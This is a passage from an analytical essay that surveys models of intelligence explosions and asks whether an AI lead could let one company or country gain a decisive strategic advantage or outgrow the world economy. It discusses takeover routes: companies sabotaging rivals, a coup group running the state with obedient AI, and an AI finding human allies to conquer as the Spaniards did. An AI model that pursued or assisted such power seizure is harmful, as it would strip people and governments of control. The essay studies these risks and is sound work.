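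Bostrom also noted that if developers shared their methods openly, they would differ mainly in their access to computing power and data. He thought a single company was more likely to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms than to get control of most of the world's computing power. If so, secrecy about methods makes it easier for one company to pull far ahead.

But the leader gains less from secrecy than the full value of being first. Copying takes time and effort, so whoever has an idea first has a short monopoly even after publishing it. Secrecy also makes hiring harder, because researchers like to publish to show other employers what they can do. Bostrom thought this mattered most to the best young researchers.

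### Companies, states and coalitions

In his note for Grace's guide, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology usually falls behind because the rest of the world does more research. Such a group normally sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In wartime a sale might strengthen an enemy, but he expected allies to share with one another until at most a handful of factions remained.

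He made a related objection to Kokotajlo's model, which was that projects pay to use each other's private innovations. A project that sells nothing has less money for other people's technology, chips and electricity. Kokotajlo answered that investors could cover these costs for some years. That is true at today's rates of growth, but less plausible in a boom. If the AI economy doubles every year while an investor's fortune stays the same, the share of the economy that the fortune can buy falls to an eighth of its original size after three years.

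*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power" to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time if progress sped up. He thought it would be harder for a company, which would already need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined.

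A state starts out much bigger and can also tax. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could let the economy grow on publicly available AI, tax it, and spend the money on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow with the economy even though the project sold nothing. This seems the best answer to Christiano's point about money, but it works only for states or companies that a state supports. The historical examples in Kokotajlo's 2019 post are limited in the same way because they are about whole countries. A great power with a thirty-year lead might have conquered the world, but one factory with the same lead probably could not have. But in a comment on Grace's guide, Kokotajlo pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had twice conquered American empires of millions. Disease and local rebels helped them, but he argued that an AI could find human allies too.

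The leader's rivals might also form a coalition, pool their ideas and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because he believed AI research depends mostly on a few exceptional people talking face to face. Christiano expected computing power, energy, data and other software to matter more. The cost of leading training runs now supports Christiano's view, and rivals can pool chips and money without bringing all their best researchers together. Keeping the pooled ideas secret would be harder, because a coalition that included much of the world would have many people who could leak to the leader. The leader would have far fewer secrets to guard and fewer people who knew them.

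Kokotajlo also argued that a successful coalition is itself a project, so one project would still end up ahead. This holds if the members accept a single command, but if they only share research, the result is closer to the spread of power predicted in the original objection.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat ideas as interchangeable and equally hard to find. Later ideas may well be harder to find, but that alone need not change a lead measured in time. If two identical cars drive up an ever steeper hill three seconds apart, the distance between them shrinks, but they still pass each point three seconds apart. The possibility that projects follow different paths matters more. One reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability, and expected projects with different starting points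 to end up in different places. A project could then be decades ahead in one field and behind in another, and a count of ideas would not show whether it could win.

Leaks may also speed up less than research does. Another reader argued that leaks depend largely on people and institutions, which change slowly, so a project could hoard many more ideas before they leaked. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive lead was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of acceleration, but he was not sure the effect would be strong enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

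His model also leaves out factories and chips, and its followers never react to being behind. Sytsma's model of two competing economies includes more of this, tracking separate gaps in the quality of technology, how intensively each side uses it, hardware and, in some versions, capital. In his simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. The follower can sometimes delay or prevent dominance if the leader's advantage comes from reinvested earnings, but it can do little once an intelligence explosion is under way.

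Kokotajlo's revised model lets ideas speed up research, but only in proportion to their number, which produces steady exponential growth when everyone hoards their ideas. The model leaves out the case in which AI systems improve AI software and so raise the growth rate itself.

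## Models of AI that improves AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model the loop of AI improving AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from a future AI that can do every task in AI software research, and they hold compute fixed from then on, so all further progress has to come from software. By software they mean everything except the chips: training algorithms, data, and whatever developers add to a model after training.

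The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test, AI systems used about half a million tokens in attempts at research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the daily total would equal the work of 20 million researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more compute to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

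### Why the threshold is one

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. Later improvements are harder to find. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

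Suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings would take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. In reality, physical limits would stop the doublings sooner.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two. Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the long run, *r* is about 0.6 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This threshold resembles the one for Yudkowsky's *k*, but researchers can estimate *r* from the record of human research.

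Growth can be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and all of them would fit into less than three months. With *r* at 0.7, a leader with a three-month head start has software about five times as good as the follower's when the follower starts, but less than twice as good after 300 days. With *r* at 3, the leader reaches the limits of software before the follower starts.

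### The equations

Davidson and Houlden write the loop out in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Research comes from labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *K*:

research = *L*^α × *K*^(1 − α)

The growth rate of software, whose level is *S*, depends on how much research there is and how hard improvements are to find:

growth rate = constant × research^λ ÷ *S*^β

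Here α is the weight of labour compared with compute. A λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

AI does all the research, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. With *K* fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(αλ − β). It rises over time if αλ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = αλ ÷ β is above 1.

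Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which gives *r* = 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before, so a project above the threshold can still take many doublings to speed up noticeably.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They think there is about a 60% chance that the explosion produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress means as much as chips and software together have recently produced in a year. They assume that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand the results.

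Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump in speed rather than later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years of software progress at the recent pace. A steady sixfold speed-up would achieve that in one year. They assume an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. In a survey they cite, the average answer from five AI researchers implied a speed-up of about 10, but the average implied 28 when the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

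Fitting ten years of progress into one would take an average speed-up of twentyfold. In most of their simulations, this requires progress to keep accelerating for a long time, which depends on *r* and on how far software is from its limits. They estimate that software could still improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They made this estimate by comparing the AI's training with a human's learning up to adulthood, which may take 10,000 times less computation, and then guessing how much better than a brain a learning system could be. They call this a massive uncertainty.

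Davidson and Houlden's value for *r* also involves a good deal of judgement. They started from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware. They then cut it to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6.

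### Doubts about *r*

Most of the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues think this biases *r* upwards. They also point out that existing estimates mostly measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run a model. Researchers are also hard to count. One set of estimates used the number of people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields.

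Chan and colleagues nonetheless calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, assuming no bottlenecks other than diminishing returns. Their *r*, about 1.4, is close to Davidson and Houlden's. But their λ is also 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise would take about three years.

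Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to representing software with a single number. Doing so implies that more copies can always make up for lower ability, so enough first-year computer science students would do better research than one of the people who led the development of GPT. He therefore separates efficiency, the research a chip yields on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Improving efficiency alone leaves the pace of research limited by the tasks that humans still do, while a project that improves only capability has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

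From recent data, he estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Each has to exceed 1, and both did in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out compute for training and experiments. The rate at which efficiency improves is by far the most important unknown, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

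### What a head start becomes

These models follow one project, or the field as a whole. To see what acceleration does to a lead, suppose that the leader's capability after *t* months is

*C*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*/12)

The leader's capability starts at 1, reaches 2 at month 6 and 4 at month 9, and would become infinite at month 12. A follower moves along the same curve some months later. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

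| Lead in time | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |

The lead in time stays the same. The multiple is 1 plus the ratio of the lead to the time left until month 12, so it grows without limit as that time runs out.

But progress must eventually stop. If it stops at month 11, the leader is at level 12 and a follower three months behind is at level 3. The follower then catches up within three months, so the leader has at most a fourfold advantage and must use it before then.

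The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on the level at which progress stops. If a project with a three-month lead stops at 10 times its starting capability, it is 3.5 times ahead at that moment. If it stops at 1,000 times, it is about 250 times ahead. Davidson and Houlden mention the scepticism of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, but they themselves expect at least several orders of magnitude. In either case the follower needs three months to catch up, although a gradual slowdown would let it close much of the gap before the leader stops improving.

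A project with more compute can overtake one with a head start. Suppose each project's pace is proportional to its compute. A follower that is three months behind and has half the leader's compute falls 9.5 times behind by month 11, and after a stop it needs 17 months to catch up. A follower with twice the leader's compute overtakes it at month 3. On this curve, a follower needs a little over 25% more compute than the leader to close a three-month gap before month 12.

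Assuming that progress is strictly proportional to compute probably exaggerates the effect. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, doubling the chips for both experiments and AI researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some work is duplicated. The follower with half the compute would then be behind by a factor of about 7.7 at month 11, still nearly twice the gap between equally equipped projects.

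### The leads in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of other companies and comes to hold about 20% of the world's AI compute. China has about 12% in mid-2026, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. By October 2027, after China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models, the gap is two months. The US government considers giving OpenBrain its American rivals' compute, which would raise its share to 50%.

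Two months is a short lead by the standards of Kokotajlo's earlier work, and it matters in the scenario only because progress is extremely fast. According to Davidson and Houlden, the *AI 2027* team estimated that an AI as good as the best human programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, and one as good as the best AI researchers 417 times as fast. At the higher speed, two months would produce as much software progress as about seventy years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's central forecast.

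### What could hold the loop back

The most common objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and in these models the supply is fixed. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could also waste less compute by catching bugs before a run and stopping it once the result is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

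This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. A project may use each gain in efficiency to train a more powerful model, and if its experiments have to grow in step with the model, it can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion would then be impossible, but they consider the question open. Davidson and Houlden make the optimistic assumption that extra labour can make up for scarce compute indefinitely. With α at 0.5 in their equation, four times as much labour always doubles the amount of research, however few chips there are.

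A project may also be unable to use so many researchers at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The usual models account for duplicated effort, but they still allow a large enough workforce to make progress at any speed. Trammell argues that there is a ceiling on the speed of progress at any given time, which rises only as people or AI systems find better ways to divide up work and combine the results.

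For AI research he sees two constraints. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not shorten each one. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other and learn from each other's results. What happens depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds.
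- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He also notes some advantages of AI researchers. They can share code and full records of their work without years of training, they could improve in what the *AI Futures Model*, a later model by Kokotajlo and others, calls "research taste", and they will presumably not leave to found a competitor.

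Training time is another obstacle, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson expect projects to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, and to rely more on improvements that need no retraining. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results barely changed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is more sceptical. He shows that growth can approach a vertical line, as in the curve above, only if the time for each trip around the loop quickly approaches zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without that. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion.

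These limits would slow every project, but they affect a lead in different ways. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train and this time cannot shrink, a follower three months behind is never more than one generation behind. Trammell's ceiling would reduce the benefit of having far more chips than a rival, because the leader could not put all its AI researchers to good use. A shortage of compute for experiments would instead favour whoever has the most chips.

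### Loops that run through chips

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software one. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and its supplier ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

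| Loop | Main delay | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | Owners of AI chips and algorithms |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | The semiconductor supply chain as well |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | Mining, construction and energy companies as well |

A single company could run the software loop with the chips and methods it already has. Forethought concludes that power could end up with one country, or even one company, if the explosion is large enough for the front runner to pull far ahead. To improve chip technology, the company would need specialists who work elsewhere. Their knowledge often passes from master to apprentice, so AI companies have little of it to train on. The company would also need factories in Taiwan and South Korea and equipment from Japan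 and the Netherlands. The production loop would involve even more participants and favour places that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software would accelerate on its own. The estimate rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90% if it expands chip production as well. These rough judgements ignore regulation and conflict, but they imply that a software-only explosion, the kind most likely to concentrate power, is the least likely of the three.

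The software loop would probably come first because it is entirely digital and has the shortest delays. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. A leader with a three-month head start could be hundreds of times ahead when the stall begins. But rivals with as much compute would need only about three months to catch up, while new chip factories take years to build. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those months to gain some control over the chip supply or shorten the delays in making chips. In a faster scenario, software improves a millionfold or more, and the resulting technology shortens those delays before progress stalls.

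## Models of one country or company outgrowing the world economy

A project that leads the world in AI software still needs factories, machines and raw materials before it can outproduce the rest of the world. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a lead in AI could grow into economic dominance. He leaves aside war and foreign intervention, and he calls his conclusions tentative. He is interested in the economic route because a country could follow it without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

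### Why a bigger economy would pull away

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both keep doubling every 30 years, it will still be about eight times as large a century from now.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its income on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more income to spend on still more of them. He illustrates the resulting superexponential growth with the equation

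*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose country A is 50% larger than country B, and A starts out growing at 3% a year and B at 2%. After 20 years A is 2.25 times as large as B, after 30 years it is 6 times as large, and after 33 years 51 times. A is about 17 years ahead of B throughout, but economies grow more and more in 17 years. (On paper, A's output becomes infinite a few months later.)

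Growth has to become very fast before one country produces nearly everything. In Davidson's example, a leader is 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, so it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. He thinks mature technology might allow output to double within weeks.

### Why the threshold is half of world output

The equation treats each country as if it were alone, but countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc that started out growing at 3% a year, the United States on its own would start out growing at only 1%, and its share would fall below 5% within 30 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others.

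Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way from a quarter of world output to a half, because it would shrink towards irrelevance if it refused to trade and so has little to threaten other countries with. He finds it more plausible that a lead in AI would raise its share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Today the United States produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere, and an eightfold gain would make that eight for every three, or about 73% of the total. The same gain would give China two thirds. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* also discusses whether AI could separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did. But Britain started from a tiny share and never came near half, so its rise is weak evidence that an already large economy could reach half.

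A group of countries could also pass the threshold together. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia produce just over 50% of world output, and would lose that majority if any one of them left.

The one-half threshold also assumes that *k* is the same everywhere, as if every country got advanced AI at the same time. If better technology made the leader's *k* three times as large as everyone else's, the threshold would fall to a quarter of world output. It would move back towards half as others copied the technology.

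### Suppliers, copying and breakaway groups

No country makes everything it needs, so Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would reduce output everywhere, perhaps to a third of its previous level. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It would need about 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

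This assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of its output while the rest of the world loses only one third, the leader's share falls to 43% and it is no longer on course to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson gives more weight to copying. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. Even if a leader tried to guard its inventions, buyers could take apart any robot or phone that reached the market. Companies also have little reason to withhold their technology, because an American firm that sells an advanced machine abroad receives the full price, while the whole country bears the loss of national advantage. To protect that advantage, the government would have to ban such sales or make foreign buyers pay for what their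 countries would learn.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is least sure about this part of the argument.

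His last objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that members might accept the risk, share an ideology that nobody expects to split, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country also has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away. One reader questioned this, because a government that relies on its population for power may not be able to restrain a few owners of AI once the population is relatively poor.

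### Resources in space

An economic lead may not last, because others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, the others could copy all its technology and still be far behind.

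It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw what was at stake. The leader could get more only if whoever arrived first could keep the others out.

Forethought has since looked at this possibility more closely. In a November 2026 podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Whoever arrives early might take scarce orbits, learn from more attempts and build with material already in space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking spacecraft, or by attacking launch sites. If the 99% figure is right, a country with a quarter of world output could have nearly all the means of reaching space, so countries' claims in space need not be proportional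 to the size of their economies.

### A company's race to build factories

A company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research before its rivals and use the lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, since better demonstrations attract investors and better algorithms get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. Davidson expects AI to do far more mental work than people by then, so the company would control almost all of the world's mental work.

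But the AI company would own very little of the world's physical capital, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. Even at $1 trillion a year, the company would need 200 years to buy half of that. It would need capital that makes more capital, such as robots that build factories and more robots, and it would have to overtake everyone else before a rival matched its AI.

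Davidson assumes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512, to $512 trillion. The table shows the results for longer doubling times.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
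| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

He himself estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would end up with less than half a percent of what everyone else owns. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital stays constant. If rivals get similar AI and their capital starts doubling just as fast, a company that is still behind never overtakes them.

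### How fast physical capital could double

Damon Binder reaches a similar doubling time by a different method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He asks how fast an economy could reproduce its physical capital if machines did all the work but technology otherwise stayed as it is. He starts with US government statistics on what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. He adds the equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest growth the whole system could sustain if it reinvested everything.

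If factories ran around the clock, the economy would double in about 11 months, after accounting for the cost of robots and computing. More expensive mining and energy, along with construction and delivery delays, would lengthen this to about 14 months. If people also consumed part of the output, doubling would take a little over two years.

These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the present American economy, machinery would first need to grow to about 16 times its current share of output. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that total output would take about five years to double for the first time if investment in the automated sector equalled 13% of GDP, and about twelve years if it equalled 0.1%. The first investment is 130 times the second, a difference of about seven doublings, so a sector that doubles roughly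 once a year would need about seven more years to catch up. A country might be able to wait that long, but a company with a nine-month monopoly could not.

Binder's calculation also suggests that a country could pull ahead without superexponential growth by reinvesting more of its output than others do. Suppose every economy has automated fully and would grow at 80% a year if it reinvested everything. If a country with a quarter of world output reinvested everything while the others reinvested half, its share would reach half in less than three years. This may be one reason to worry about governments that can hold down their citizens' consumption. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the race to build industry.

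Much shorter doubling times would require better technology as well as automation. Davidson and MacAskill describe a progression from AI that directs human workers, to robots that build more robots, to manufacturing with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

Davidson has since become less sceptical about the company. He originally used the doubling time that AI would make possible when it first matched human workers. After readers questioned this, he decided he should have used the one at the end of the software intelligence explosion, when rivals begin to catch up in software. By then the company would have had longer to experiment, and its AI would be much more capable and might learn more from each robot it built. The company's capital might also double faster as it grew. One reader pointed out that if the doubling time starts at 2.4 months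 and halves with every three doublings, the company still passes $400 trillion in nine months.

In the scenario Davidson then thought most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles in about a month at first and then faster. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months. To reach $400 trillion, it would need to double its capital every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though he found its success more plausible than before.

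He sees one advantage that a company has over a country. It can more easily stop its technology from spreading, because a single management can refuse any sale that would help its rivals. But a government would have strong national security reasons to step in, since a company that owned so much industry could use it to make weapons.

### A small country six months ahead

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious, and argued in an exchange about the essay that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead, AI progressed as fast as in *AI 2027*, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Israel could sell software, medicines and entertainment, use the money to buy raw materials, and build advanced robots while its rivals were still converting their first factories. He reasoned that if everything moved 100 times faster, six months would be equivalent to about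 50 years of normal military progress, and a lead of 20 to 40 years might be enough for Israel to defeat the United States.

Kokotajlo first imagined that Israel had 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He then conceded that the United States, with so many more chips, would catch up quickly. The example works only if Israel's lead somehow survives that disadvantage. It also assumes that the lead does not shrink as progress speeds up, which was the mistake in his 2019 argument. In *AI 2027*, the gap narrows to two months. At 100 times the normal pace, that equals about 17 years of normal progress, which is less than he thought Israel would need.

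Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much AI would speed up copying. Kokotajlo argued that however quickly AI had designed a new product, engineers would need just as long as they do today to take it apart and work out how to make it. He also expected an automated company to leak less. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because a copier has the finished product to learn from. They turned out to have different copiers in mind, since Kokotajlo was thinking of people without comparable AI and Davidson of countries that had it.

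Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous during a software explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He compared it to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much more capable. But he expected followers to get equally good AI once software progress stalled, and they would have time to recover if the industrial build-up still had years to run. Kokotajlo expected software and industry to take off at nearly the same time, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy. Their disagreement is largely about how soon physical capital could double within a few months, and nobody has good evidence about that.

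Davidson also replied that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, let alone Israel, and that AI would be worth most to whoever could combine it with them. An American company might direct German workers in German factories to build new robots. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax their output and where they would build the next generation of robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

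Kokotajlo agreed that much of the production would happen abroad, but he thought the leader could still dominate. Europeans had built mines, factories and railways in Africa, Asia and America and taken the profits and power, and he thought outsiders could do so again. Davidson answered that Israel as a country would win only if its government and its AI company acted as one. Otherwise the company would do most of its business with foreigners, and the question would again be whether a single company could outgrow the world.

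Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. For example, Davidson said that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could find a way around ASML, perhaps by buying it or outbidding it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson expected that to take many months, and thought the leading AI company's best chance was to prevent rivals from building comparable AI for years.

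A country or company that outgrew the world might still lack what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that his essay had overlooked this. An economy far enough ahead might eventually develop a way to disarm a nuclear rival. In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, since economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. That holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. For example, the United States has eight times Britain's output, which is three doublings, but its technology is not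 90 years ahead.

### Why most economists expect slower growth

Most economists do not expect growth of this kind. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists and several other groups about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists raised their forecast for 2050 only to 3.5%. At that rate output doubles every 20 years, far too slowly for Davidson's argument. Their 80% range was wide, from 1% to 7%, but even 7% is far below a yearly doubling.

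The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey lists respondents' reasons: new technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, power plants and factories take years to build, populations are ageing, and no rich country has sustained double-digit growth.

A more general reason is that production has "weak links", steps that hold up everything else. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 published debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy imagines that invention requires many tasks and that machines learn to do half of them instantly, while the other half take as long as before. If the people freed move to the remaining tasks, progress doubles in speed but does not explode. If machines take over only 1% of tasks each year while invention gets 1% harder, growth stays constant, much as it did in the 20th century.

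Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of this kind from American data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the model puts output only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that even this scenario puts automation too late, and expects growth of at least 30%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth could accelerate, but only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

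Weak links would be a particular problem for the company in Davidson's calculation. It has almost unlimited mental labour but very few factories, so much of the income could go to factory owners.

Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate, replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once. He thought output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold even if AI could not do a quarter of tasks. He gave a 65% chance that such AI would lead to growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy gave 10% to 20%.

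Binder has the strongest answer to the economists. If machines do all the work, human labour no longer limits growth, and his figures already include mines, factories and construction delays. He argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen. But his yearly doubling begins only after the obstacles to using AI are gone, and the economists did not have to assume full automation. The survey's rapid scenario described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, and respondents were told that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

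## What economists have measured about how innovations leak

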